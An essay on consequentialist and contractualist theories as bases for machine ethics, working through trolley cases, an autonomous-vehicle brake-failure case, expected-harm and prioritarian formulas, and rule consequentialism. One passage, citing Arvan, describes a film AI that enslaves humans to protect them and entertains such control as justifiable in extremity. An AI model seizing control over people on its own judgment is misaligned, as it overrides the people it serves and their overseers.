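# Consequentialist and contractualist theories as foundations for machine moral reasoning about harm

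## What a machine needs from a moral theory when every option harms someone

Machine ethics is the part of computer science and philosophy that tries to give automated systems a usable sense of right and wrong. Most of the time, a delivery robot or a self-driving car can operate without hurting anybody, and an instruction to avoid harm is enough. The instruction fails when every available action hurts someone or puts someone at risk, because it then rules out every action. The machine needs a rule for choosing among bad options, and two families of moral theory, consequentialism and contractualism, offer candidates.

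Self-driving cars made the problem practical. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, explains why engineers cannot eliminate it. Cars are heavy and fast, share the road with unpredictable pedestrians, cyclists and animals, and cannot always stop in time. Handing control back to a human often won't help, since human reactions are too slow. Braking is the best response in many emergencies, but it may not be realistic on a slippery road or with heavy traffic close behind. So somebody has to decide beforehand how the car will respond, and different settings endanger different people.

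Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry defines act consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than any other act open to the agent. The entry splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Consequentialists may count only pleasure and pain, or the satisfaction of preferences, or a longer list of goods. They may judge acts by their actual results or only by their expected ones. Rule consequentialism judges an act by rules instead of by the act's own consequences, so an act is wrong if it violates the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences.

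Contractualism ties right and wrong to principles that people could agree to, or that nobody could reasonably reject. In the version Nyholm describes, people choose shared rules for self-interested reasons in an imagined, unforced agreement. T. M. Scanlon's version uses the second test and does not rely on self-interest. Contractualists disagree about how self-driving cars should handle crashes. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everyone has a selfish reason to want cars that minimise total harm, since such cars give each person the best chance of surviving a crash. Derek Leben draws on John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing whose place one will occupy, and argues that cars should protect whoever would come off worst. Derek Parfit tried to combine rule consequentialism with Kantian and contractualist ideas in what he called the Triple Theory.

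### Criterion and procedure

A moral theory can provide a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing them. Someone can accept the act-consequentialist criterion without calculating expected values before each choice, though *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* observes that it is natural to suppose the two go together. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate, even though act consequentialists give rules no place in the criterion. Hooker also warns that this combination can be problematic.

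The distinction between a moral criterion and a decision procedure affects what a programmer should write. The legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney holds that utilitarians would want cars that compute the expected utility of each option and crash accordingly. Nyholm doubts this. Surveys suggest that people would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. If enough people switched to such cars from ordinary, more dangerous ones, total deaths could fall, and a utilitarian should then recommend software that is not utilitarian in any single crash. That recommendation changes the procedure but keeps the utilitarian criterion. It also matters whose act we are judging, since the car's designer and the regulator who licenses it face different choices from the one that arises in the half-second before impact.

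Limits on computing power give another reason to keep a theory's criterion of right action separate from its decision procedure. In *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, Stenseke (2025) analyses decision problems drawn from consequentialism, deontology (the ethics of duties) and virtue ethics. He finds nearly all of them intractable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Stenseke proposes that a theory should not require its agent to solve problems that exceed the agent's resources. This is a reasonable demand on a decision procedure, but it is less clear that it applies to a criterion, which could be true of acts that nobody can identify in time. Intractability is also not a problem for a choice between two options that affect six people, but it becomes serious when a program has to trace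 the long-run effects of many options at once.

### What a formal version must specify

Turning a theory into a program involves two tasks, which Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, keep separate. One is to describe the situation in a computer language, and the other is to write down the principle that sorts the options. Between them, they require five things:

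- a set of options, limited to what the machine can actually carry out;
- the people affected, including those whom only one of the options would endanger;
- the possible outcomes of each option, with their probabilities;
- a measure of how much harm each outcome does to each person;
- a rule that takes all of this and marks every option "permitted" or "forbidden".

A theory that adds up harms has to compare one person's harms with another's. If Jones wants something done and Smith wants it not done, their choices show what each prefers, but they cannot show whose preference is stronger, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. Programmers can avoid this problem by counting only deaths and counting every death equally, but this ignores injuries.

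The form of the rule also matters when every option harms someone. Sarmiento and colleagues list principles that other researchers have already formalised, each as a condition that makes an action impermissible. Act utilitarianism forbids an action if some alternative has better consequences overall, while a code of conduct forbids an action that breaks one of its prohibitions. If there are finitely many options and all of them can be ranked, the utilitarian rule always permits at least one. It permits both of two options that tie for best, although the encyclopedia's definition, read literally, would make neither right. A code of conduct applies to each option separately, so it can forbid them all and leave the machine with no permissible action.

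The simple definition of harm is that an act harms a person when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. It appeals to programmers because it requires only a comparison between two states of the world, but it has difficulty with cases like one that Sarmiento and colleagues describe. A village draws its drinking water from a river below a lake. Two factories start production at the same moment, and the waste from either one would be enough to make the water untreatable. The villagers would still have no water if only one factory were operating, so neither factory harms them under the simple definition, even though the two together have cut off their supply.

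Comparing states can also assign harm to the wrong person. Suppose a hitman shoots one of the people on a railway track just before a train changes course. A program that compares the states before and after, and attributes every change to whoever controlled the switch, will attribute the murder to that person. More careful formal definitions of harm exist, and they matter most for the trolley cases.

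### Four trolley cases

Philosophers test moral principles on a small stock of invented emergencies. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Whoever is on the chosen track will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by having an innocent person executed, and with doctors who could save several patients by killing someone for "spare parts". The puzzle is why the driver should steer towards the one man when the judge may not sacrifice one person to save five. Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, gave the puzzle its familiar name, the trolley problem. The versions that later writers use come largely from Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*.

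In Switch, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Loop is the same except that the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still hit them if the one man's body did not stop it. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. In Transplant, five patients will die without new organs, and a surgeon could save them by killing a healthy man for his organs, though he has refused to volunteer.

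| Case | Could the agent still save the five if the one person were not there? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Yes | Permitted |
| Loop | No | Permitted |
| Footbridge | No | Forbidden |
| Transplant | No | Forbidden |

Thomson's verdicts differ across the four cases, although in each case either one person dies or five do. A rule that looks only at the number of deaths would have to treat the cases alike. It is less clear how far to rely on these verdicts. Thomson reports that everybody asked about Transplant and Footbridge condemned the killing, but the questioning was informal, and the approval of Switch and Loop rests mainly on Thomson's own sense of the cases. Thomson also concedes that some people feel more discomfort about Loop than about Switch.

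Foot explains the contrast by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone on either track and should do the least injury possible, whereas the doctors would be injuring one person in order to help others. This distinction is lost under the simple definition of harm, because a surgeon who leaves the young man alone leaves five patients worse off than they would otherwise have been and so harms all five. Foot considered and set aside a rival explanation, the doctrine of double effect, on which a harm foreseen as a side effect may be permissible even when the same harm intended as a means is not. In Foot's counterexample, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth. Making the gas still seems wrong, even though the death would be only a side effect.

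Thomson replied that Foot's distinction cannot account for Switch. The bystander, unlike the driver, would merely let five people die by doing nothing and would kill one by acting, yet may still act. The surgeon's use of the young man does not explain why the surgeon acts wrongly, either. On Thomson's test, an agent uses the one only if the rescue would have been impossible had that person vanished beforehand. In Loop, the agent needs the one man's body, but turning the trolley still seems acceptable. Thomson concluded that the bystander may act because he redirects an existing threat from more people to fewer, by means that do not themselves violate anyone's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge fails this last condition because it violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. Thomson did not find it clear why morality should contain such an exemption, and a programmer who copied it into code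 would be copying a pattern in the verdicts without a reason for it.

### The brake-failure case

Deaths are seldom certain in real emergencies. Foot noted in 1967 that the man on the track might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and cling on as the tram went by. Nyholm, drawing on earlier work with Jilles Smids, argues that trolley cases mislead about crashes in three ways. They treat outcomes as certain, leave out most of the facts that would matter on a real road, and set aside legal and moral responsibility. Adding probabilities to a case fixes at least the first problem.

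A vehicle's brakes fail. If it stays on course, five people on the road each face an independent 0.3 risk of death. If it swerves, one person on the pavement faces a 0.9 risk. There is no other option, and nobody else is in danger.

| Measure | Stay on course | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Greatest risk to any one person | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 0.83 | 0.9 |
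| Chance that two or more people die | 0.47 | 0 |

Expected deaths are the sum of the individual risks, which is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for staying on course and 0.9 for swerving, so by that measure the vehicle should swerve. Staying on course is better for minimising the greatest individual risk, since swerving exposes the pedestrian to three times the risk that each of the five would face. It also gives a slightly higher chance that nobody dies, because all five survive with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, while the pedestrian survives with probability 0.1. Only the last two rows of the table depend on the risks being independent. If the five would all live or all die together, the chance of at least one death from staying on course would drop to 0.3, but expected deaths would still be 1.5.

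The case is structurally closer to Switch than to Footbridge, because the vehicle does not need the pedestrian in order to spare the five, and it would be better for everyone if the pavement were empty. The control software is also in the position of the tram driver rather than the bystander. Thomson says that a driver who does nothing drives the trolley into the five and kills them, so staying on course is hard to describe as merely letting people die. Foot's advice to such a driver was to do the least injury possible, but that does not settle this case, because "least injury" could mean the smallest expected total or the smallest burden on any one person. Foot also allowed that it may matter whether the victim had any part in the danger to begin with, and someone walking on a pavement could fairly claim to have had none.

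### Why exact wording is hard

All of these figures depend on a prior decision about what counts as harm. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that every way of fixing the meaning of moral terms for a machine goes wrong. Strict definitions make the machine rigid. For example, one strict reading of Kant's command to treat people as ends forbids starting physical force against anyone, so a machine that followed it could not drag a person off an unsafe bridge. Adding a list of exceptions does not solve the problem, because people disagree about what belongs on the list.

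Loose terms make a machine unpredictable. Arvan gives the example of the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer ordered not to let humans come to harm concludes that it must enslave them for their own protection. A programmer could forbid such measures outright, but that would make the machine too rigid again. Arvan thinks that even temporary enslavement might be justified if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Letting the machine learn what moral terms mean from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because people behave badly. A Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users was making racist and genocidal remarks within a day.

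The argument relies heavily on film plots and proves less than it seems to. Because people disagree about every strict definition, some will object to whatever the machine does, but that doesn't mean it will do worse than a frightened human driver. Still, the same dilemma easily arises in the brake-failure case. If "harm" means only death, the program can take into account that the pedestrian would probably die, but not whether the five would probably escape with broken legs or end up paralysed. If "harm" means whatever is seriously bad for a person, the program has to work out for itself how many broken legs equal a death, and nobody can be sure beforehand what answer it will reach.

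Even if developers agreed on the vocabulary, they would still have to turn a theory into a working machine. Stenseke divides this into four steps: interpreting the theory, turning it into a way of making decisions, turning that into an algorithm, and putting the algorithm to work in a particular environment. Each step leaves room for interpretation, and the people competent to judge the early steps, mostly philosophers, are seldom competent to judge the later ones. Two teams could therefore agree completely on what Bentham meant and still build vehicles that respond differently to the same brake failure.

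## Minimising expected harm: act consequentialism

Act consequentialism looks easier to program than the other theories a development team might start from. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025), a review of how philosophical ideas can enter machine learning, calls consequentialism the most straightforward starting point for computation. Ease of programming is no evidence that a theory is true, but act consequentialism's defenders also give moral arguments for it, most of which have nothing to do with computers.

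### The case for adding up harms

The *Introduction* chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism bases its moral case on the claim that suffering is bad and well-being is good, whoever's they are. Anyone who thinks that something else can override well-being has to explain how. Familiar moral rules do little to explain this, because the plausible ones, such as the rule against theft, mostly protect well-being anyway. It also makes no difference to the victims whether somebody killed them or let them die. The chapter casts doubt on whether anyone can make that distinction consistently. A doctor who unplugs a dying patient's life support seems to let the patient die, while a gangster who pulls the same plug to silence an informant seems to kill.

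A thought experiment links equal concern for everyone to adding up expected harms. Suppose that six road users must settle how a vehicle will respond to the brake failure before they learn who will be on the road and who on the pavement, and that each is equally likely to end up in any of the six places. If the vehicle stays on course, each faces a risk of 5/6 × 0.3 = 0.25. If it swerves, each faces 1/6 × 0.9 = 0.15, so all six should prefer swerving. Each person's risk is the expected number of deaths divided by six, so the option with fewer expected deaths always gives everyone the lower risk. According to *Introduction*, such a unanimous preference undermines any later claim that the vehicle mistreated one of them. The pedestrian could reply that he was never ignorant of his place, and that a cautious chooser might guard against the worst place instead of averaging over all six.

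Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, adds reasons that apply to machines in particular. A computer adds up harms more reliably and impartially than a person. It also never faces conflicting duties, because the theory has only one. In Della Foresta's example, an out-of-control car is about to hit an automated vehicle with five people in it. A second automated vehicle, carrying one person, is in the next lane and drives off the road to make room. This works only if both vehicles follow the same impartial rule. If the second one always protected its own passenger, the first would have no room to avoid the collision.

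Impartial counting is feasible in practice. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares motion planners that consider risk only from the vehicle's own perspective, only from other road users' perspectives, or from everyone's. In large-scale simulations, including everyone's perspective reduced the overall risk in the scene. This result supports the approach for anyone who already wants to minimise total risk, but it does not show that total risk is the right thing to minimise.

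### The rule as a formula

Let P(o | a) be the probability of outcome o if the machine takes option a, and let hᵢ(o) be the harm that this outcome does to person i. The expected total harm of the option is then

H(a) = Σᵢ Σₒ P(o | a) × hᵢ(o)

and the rule is to choose an option for which H is lowest. If a death counts as 1 and everything else as 0, each person's contribution is just that person's risk of dying. In the brake-failure case, H is 1.5 for staying on course and 0.9 for swerving, so the vehicle must swerve.

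The formula assumes that harms to different people are comparable on a single scale and that the machine knows the probabilities. Swerving has the lower total only while the risk to each of the five is above 0.18, so if a sensor reports 0.3 when the true risk is 0.15, the vehicle will swerve onto the pavement even though staying on course has the lower expected harm. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* points out that real decisions also raise the question of how cautious to be when the probabilities are unclear, which the formula does not address. The list of options must also be complete. If the planner has overlooked the option of scraping to a halt along a wall, minimising H over the other two options will not reveal it.

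Probabilities also cause problems for the theory's rivals. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, considers a rule that allows an agent to rescue five people only if the risk to one bystander stays below 20%. This rule permits an intervention that raises the five's chance of survival from 10% to 20% and the bystander's risk from 0 to 19%. It forbids one that raises the five's chance from 1% to 99% and the bystander's risk from 19.9% to 20.01%. The permitted intervention prevents 0.5 expected deaths among the five and adds 0.19 for the bystander, whereas the forbidden one would prevent 4.9 and add about 0.001. The example counts against any rule with a fixed cut-off, but not against a rule on which the acceptable risk rises with the number of lives at stake.

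### Axioms from social choice theory

If several principles can be programmed, a developer needs a way to compare them. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, borrow one from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They treat an ethical principle as a function that takes a set of plans and returns the permissible ones, and they formalise five. Utilitarianism permits the plans with the best final state. Hedonism, in their unusual sense, permits every plan that leaves things better than at the start. No New Harm forbids introducing a harm, Remove Harm forbids leaving an existing harm in place, and Harm Avoidance forbids both. The three harm principles excuse any harm that would occur under every available plan.

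The seven properties concern what happens to the verdicts when the set of plans changes.

| Property | In plain words | Utilitarianism | Hedonism | The three harm principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permissible | Yes | No | No |
| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permissible plans rules out none of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
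| Cut | Removing impermissible plans never makes a permissible plan impermissible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aizerman | Removing impermissible plans never makes another impermissible plan permissible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chernoff | A permissible plan stays permissible whichever other plans disappear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sen | If two sets share a permissible plan, whatever is permissible in their overlap is permissible in both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
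| Arrow | If a smaller set keeps at least one permissible plan, its permissible plans are exactly the old ones that remain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Utilitarianism has all seven. Limarga and colleagues illustrate the failure of consistency preservation with a robot in a burning office. The staff will be hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the building will suffer more damage unless the robot fights the fire immediately. If both count as harms, Harm Avoidance permits no plan.

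The brake-failure case shows why the Aizerman property fails. Limarga and colleagues leave probabilities and degrees of harm to future work, so suppose that being in serious danger counts as a harm and that the five are already in danger. No New Harm then permits only staying on course, Remove Harm permits only swerving, and Harm Avoidance permits neither. If a lorry parked on the pavement makes swerving impossible, the danger to the five becomes unavoidable, and Harm Avoidance permits staying on course. Removing one forbidden option has made the other permissible. That change seems sensible, and the real defect is that Harm Avoidance forbade both options in the original case.

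The fact that utilitarianism satisfies all seven properties supports it less than it seems to. Any rule that gives each option a fixed score and permits those with the best score will also satisfy them, provided the list of options is finite. Such rules include one that minimises the greatest risk to any one person and one that maximises the number of deaths. The properties give us reason to rank options consistently, but they don't determine whether to rank them by adding up harms.

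### Giving larger risks more weight

The expected-harm rule ignores how harm is distributed. A 0.9 risk to one person counts the same as a 0.009 risk to each of a hundred people, though many would think spreading the risk fairer. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) observed that using the expected number of fatalities does nothing to promote an equitable balance of risks. The legal scholar Matthew Adler makes the same objection about well-being in Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026) and proposes prioritarianism as a remedy.

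Prioritarianism is the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) explains it with Parfit's example of a world whose two halves know nothing of each other. In one version, half the population has 100 units of well-being and half has 200. In the other, everyone has 145. Many people prefer the equal version, although its total is lower. If they were right to prefer it because inequality is bad in itself, making the better-off half worse off would be in one way good even if nobody gained. Parfit avoided this result by saying that raising someone from 100 to 145 matters more than raising someone from 145 to 200.

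A simple way to apply the idea to risks is to raise each person's risk to a power k before adding:

Hₖ(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a)ᵏ

When k is 1, this is the expected number of deaths. When k is greater than 1, concentrated risks count for more than the same total spread thinly.

| k | Stay on course: 5 × 0.3ᵏ | Swerve: 0.9ᵏ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 | Swerve |
| 1.2 | 1.18 | 0.88 | Swerve |
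| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.85 | Stay |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.81 | Stay |

The pedestrian's risk is three times that of each of the five, so staying on course has the lower score when 5 is less than 3ᵏ, which means k must exceed log 5 / log 3, or about 1.47. As k grows, the largest individual risk increasingly determines the score, and the rule approaches minimising the greatest risk anyone faces. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, notes the same limit for prioritarianism in general, which approaches absolute priority for the worst off as the weighting gets steeper.

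Adler, however, would not apply the weighting to risks. His preferred version, ex post prioritarianism, first works out how well each person's whole life would go in every possible outcome, then weights those lives, then averages over the probabilities. If the six people in the brake-failure case are alike in every other respect, each death lowers the weighted total by the same amount. The vehicle therefore minimises expected deaths and swerves, however steep the weighting. It stays on course only under an ex ante version, which gives extra weight to bad prospects.

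Both versions have a drawback. Suppose one option is certain to kill Ann and leave Ben unharmed, while under another a coin toss decides which of them dies and which gets a broken finger. With k = 2, the certain death scores 1 and the coin toss about 0.5, so the ex ante rule chooses the coin toss. Yet however the coin lands, the result is a death and a broken finger instead of just a death. The choice therefore violates a principle Adler calls Dominance, which forbids preferring an option that is sure to turn out worse. Someone who thinks Ann deserved a chance may be willing to accept this violation.

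The ex post version can recommend what is worse for a person even when nobody else is involved. In Chappell's example, a man will be happier if a coin lands heads, and he can arrange either a large extra benefit in case of heads or a small one in case of tails. Because he would be worse off with tails, ex post prioritarianism may favour the small benefit, even though the large one gives him the better prospect. Adler accepts this kind of result because he thinks respecting how people's lives actually go is more important than respecting their prospects.

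Chappell thinks utilitarians can explain away the appeal of giving priority to the worse off. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a millionaire, and experiments suggest that people mistakenly apply the same thinking to units of well-being. Utilitarians can respond similarly to the view that it is worse to add to a risk that is already high. Raising someone's risk of death from 0.89 to 0.90 reduces their expected life by exactly as much as raising it from 0 to 0.01, so it is not obvious why the first increase should matter more.

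### What could fix k

A programmer who accepts the ex ante version still needs a number for how much weight to give worse-off people relative to better-off people. Adler leaves that balance to further deliberation, which is reasonable in philosophy but doesn't give the programmer a value to use. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) needs several such numbers, because its cost function adds up terms for total risk, equality, the worst-placed person and responsibility, each multiplied by a weight that somebody has to choose.

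Surveys of public attitudes are one possible source, but they support different conclusions. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* compares the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent risk of 1/N for everybody. Keeney had shown that a preference for spreading risk favours the independent risks, while an aversion to catastrophes favours the certain single death. Most respondents were averse to catastrophes. That attitude favours swerving in the brake-failure case, because staying on course has a 0.47 chance of killing two or more people. *Equity in Social Risk*, however, reports that people judging policies consider how deaths and risks are distributed as well as the number of deaths. Neither finding yields a value for k, and even a unanimous survey would only establish what people prefer.

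Setting k at 1.5 because one wants the vehicle to stay on course would be circular, but the choice would also affect other cases. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the threshold would rise to log 5 / log 2, or about 2.32, and a vehicle with k = 1.5 or even k = 2 would swerve. A developer who chose k with one case in mind can therefore check whether it gives believable verdicts in others.

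### Killing one to save five

In Switch, the expected-harm rule requires the bystander to turn the trolley, whereas Thomson said only that he may. In Footbridge it requires pushing the heavy man, and in Transplant it requires the surgeon to operate, provided that the killing would have no further bad effects. *The Mere Means Objection*, from the same online textbook, grants that utilitarianism has this implication in stylised cases. Prioritarian weighting does not change these verdicts, because everyone at risk is certain to die and 1ᵏ is always 1, so the totals remain five against one.

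Critics think the verdict on Transplant is enough to refute the theory. One reply is that no real surgeon could be confident that the killing would stay secret. If it came out, people would avoid hospitals, and many more than five might die. This is a good reason for a consequentialist to keep surgeons, and surgical robots, from killing their patients. But the reply makes the killing wrong only because of the scandal it might cause, and most people would condemn the surgeon even if nobody ever found out.

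Defenders also argue against the prohibition on killing one person to save more. *Introduction* asks what an onlooker should hope for when a stranger can prevent five killings only by committing one. An impartial onlooker should surely hope for one killing instead of five. If that killing would be wrong, the onlooker should therefore hope that the stranger acts wrongly. The textbook takes this to show that the prohibition cannot matter as much as the lives. An opponent can answer that the argument mistakenly treats what it would be good to have happen and what a person may do to somebody else as the same question.

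Other replies change the case so that the act improves even the victim's chances, judged before anyone knows who the victim will be. In Caspar Hare's version of Footbridge, all six people are inside suitcases that have been shuffled, so nobody knows who is on the bridge. Toppling the suitcase off the bridge raises everyone's chance of survival from 1/6 to 5/6. *Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013) discusses a medical counterpart by Julian Savulescu. A disease leaves its victims unconscious, and only one in six will recover. Doctors can identify a patient who would survive and extract enough antibodies from their blood to save five others, but the extraction is fatal. Anyone who might catch the disease has reason to favour the extractions.

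These cases do make killing one to save five look more reasonable, but they do it by removing the victim who knows that he is not among the five and has nothing to gain. The healthy man in Transplant is such a victim, and he can accept everything Hare and Savulescu say and still object to the surgeon. A consequentialist then has to accept the theory's verdict on Transplant or change the theory, either by judging rules instead of acts or by counting a killing as a worse outcome than a death.

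Opponents who defend an absolute prohibition on killing the healthy man have to uphold it even if killing him would save a million people, which looks fanatical. Those who let the prohibition give way at some number have to say which number and why, much as the prioritarian has to find a value for k.

### Computing the answer

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, measures how the computation needed grows with the number of options. If the machine already knows the value of each option, finding the best of n options takes a number of steps proportional to n. If it can combine actions, four possible actions yield 15 combinations, or 64 when the order matters. Thirty actions yield more than a billion combinations, even when the order is ignored.

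Prediction is even harder. Programs often represent causes and effects as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them, so no method can do either efficiently in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Finding the best policy for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and has to plan over an unlimited future is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every instance, however long it runs. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

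The traditional answer is that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered a criterion of rightness and not a decision procedure. Della Foresta adds that a machine needs only to do as well as a human, who is further from omniscience, and that it can use shortcuts such as discounting distant effects. Stenseke's results also concern the worst case, and they apply to theories of duty and virtue too, so they are no reason to prefer those theories to consequentialism.

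They do leave the programmer with a trade-off. Inference is manageable when the network is simple enough, but Stenseke points out that nothing guarantees a simple network captures the real causes. In the brake-failure case, adding up the risks is trivial, and nearly all the work is in estimating the figures 0.3 and 0.9. A vehicle with half a second to decide has to get those figures from a simplified model of the road, and if the model is wrong, the vehicle may minimise the wrong total.

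## Choosing the best rules: rule consequentialism

Rule consequentialism condemns the surgeon in Transplant even if nobody would ever find out about the killing. People are safer, and feel safer, in a society whose surgeons accept a rule against killing patients, so the best code of rules includes one. A rule that permitted killing in secret would do worse, because patients would learn about the exception. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* traces this way of thinking to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should guide the framing of rules, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

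### Scoring codes and judging acts

Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, quotes Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if the best code forbids it. The best code is the one that would produce the most expected well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Internalising a rule against lying means feeling guilty when one lies, resenting other people's lies and thinking these reactions justified, as well as obeying the rule. The burdens of teaching a code count against it, and if two codes tie, the one closer to conventional morality determines what is wrong.

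Parfit reached a similar view from the Kantian idea that people should follow principles everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. He thought that only the optimific principles, those whose universal acceptance would make things go best, pass this test. Chappell points out that by "best" Parfit means what everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view, which may not be the largest total of well-being.

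Both versions have two steps. Let q be the share of people who accept a code R, let v(o) be the value of outcome o, and let T(R) be the cost of teaching the code. The code's score is

V(R) = Σₒ P(o | R, q) × v(o) − T(R)

1. Find the code R* with the highest score.
2. Mark an act as wrong if and only if R* forbids it.

Nothing in step 2 refers to the consequences of the particular act, and this is where the theory parts from act consequentialism.

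The burden of teaching moral codes can reverse their ranking. In an example from the encyclopedia, a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. But teaching the demanding code uses up 7 units of good and teaching the simple one uses up 1, so the simple code is better overall by 1 unit.

### The brake failure as a policy

In one brake failure, swerving reduces expected deaths from 1.5 to 0.9, a saving of 0.6. A rule consequentialist has to ask what would happen if vehicles generally swerved in such cases and people knew it. Some pedestrians might stop walking beside busy roads and drive instead. Some buyers might keep older, more dangerous cars because they did not want to own one that could mount a pavement. Suppose there are n such emergencies a year, and that through side effects like these a known policy of swerving causes C more deaths a year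 than a known policy of staying on course. The swerving rule then has the better score only if

0.6n > C

The figures below are stipulated, with C set at 30.

| Emergencies a year | Deaths that swerving prevents | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | Stay on course |
| 50 | 30 | Tie |
| 100 | 60 | Swerve |

At 50 emergencies the two rules tie, and Hooker's tie-breaker favors the one closer to conventional morality. The table also treats C as fixed. If C grew in proportion to n, the better rule would depend only on whether the side effects came to more or less than 0.6 deaths per emergency, regardless of the number of emergencies.

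The question of C's size is a small instance of an old dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Harsanyi and others argued that trust would break down in a society where everyone knew that people tried to make every decision by calculating the overall good. Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not. A manufacturer might hope to avoid the problem by keeping its policy secret, but rule consequentialists would object because they hold that a moral code must be suitable for public knowledge, as the 2023 revision of the encyclopedia's *Rule Consequentialism* explains.

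An act-consequentialist regulator would make the same calculation, because adopting a policy is an act with consequences. The two theories differ on single crashes. Suppose there are 20 emergencies a year, which makes staying on course the better rule, and that in one of them the vehicle could swerve without anyone ever learning why. Swerving would prevent 0.6 expected deaths and frighten nobody, so it would be right under act consequentialism but still wrong under rule consequentialism.

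### Rule worship

Critics call it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. They think this is irrational, especially for someone who chose the rule for its consequences. Chappell points out that a principle's benefits may all come from other cases, which gives no reason to think well of the act it recommends in this one. Parfit granted that if all that ultimately mattered was how well things went, it could not be wrong to do what we knew would make things go best.

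Following a rule looks more sensible when breaking it would do only slightly more good. In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Agrawal and Danks quote an example from W. D. Ross in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought that only a much greater disparity could justify breaking the promise.

For large differences, Hooker replies that the best code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disaster, even if they have to break other rules to do it. This rule does not turn the theory back into act consequentialism, because it applies only when far more is at stake on one side. The rule is vague, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that what counts as a disaster may depend on which other rule would have to be broken. For example, a loss may be large enough to justify lying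 but not injuring an innocent person.

Philosophers may be able to accept that vagueness, but a programmer has to resolve it. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, add that when every option is a disaster, the rule requires preventing the bigger one. If 1.5 and 0.9 expected deaths both count as disasters, the vehicle must swerve, and in deadly emergencies the disaster rule becomes hard to distinguish from minimising expected harm. If the rule against harming the innocent holds unless breaking it would save at least, say, five lives, the vehicle must stay on course. The two-step formula at least offers a way to choose between these readings, whereas prioritarianism had no comparable test for choosing its exponent k. A developer can score codes with thresholds of half a death, one death or five deaths, and adopt whichever does best.

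A related objection is that rule consequentialism is incoherent, because its aim is to produce the best consequences, yet it forbids some acts that would do so. Hooker denies that the theory has this overriding aim. He says it consists of two claims, that consequences alone determine which rules to select and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. Agents can follow the rules because they want to act in impartially defensible ways. Hooker admits that this defence is less convincing for people drawn to rule consequentialism because they already wanted to maximise the good. His own case for the theory is that it explains and justifies the moral rules most people already believe in.

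### Collapse

Suppose the best code forbids stealing, but in some situation stealing would do more good than not stealing. A code with an exception for that situation seems better. If we add an exception for every situation in which breaking a rule would do more good, the code forbids exactly what act consequentialism forbids, so choosing rules first makes no difference.

Hooker replies that the argument would work only if the theory evaluated codes by the results of perfect compliance. It evaluates them by the results of teaching and accepting them, and codes with long lists of exceptions do badly by that standard. People are tempted to convince themselves that an exception applies whenever that would be convenient, others are less sure that their property is safe, and the lists are too complicated to teach to each new generation of children.

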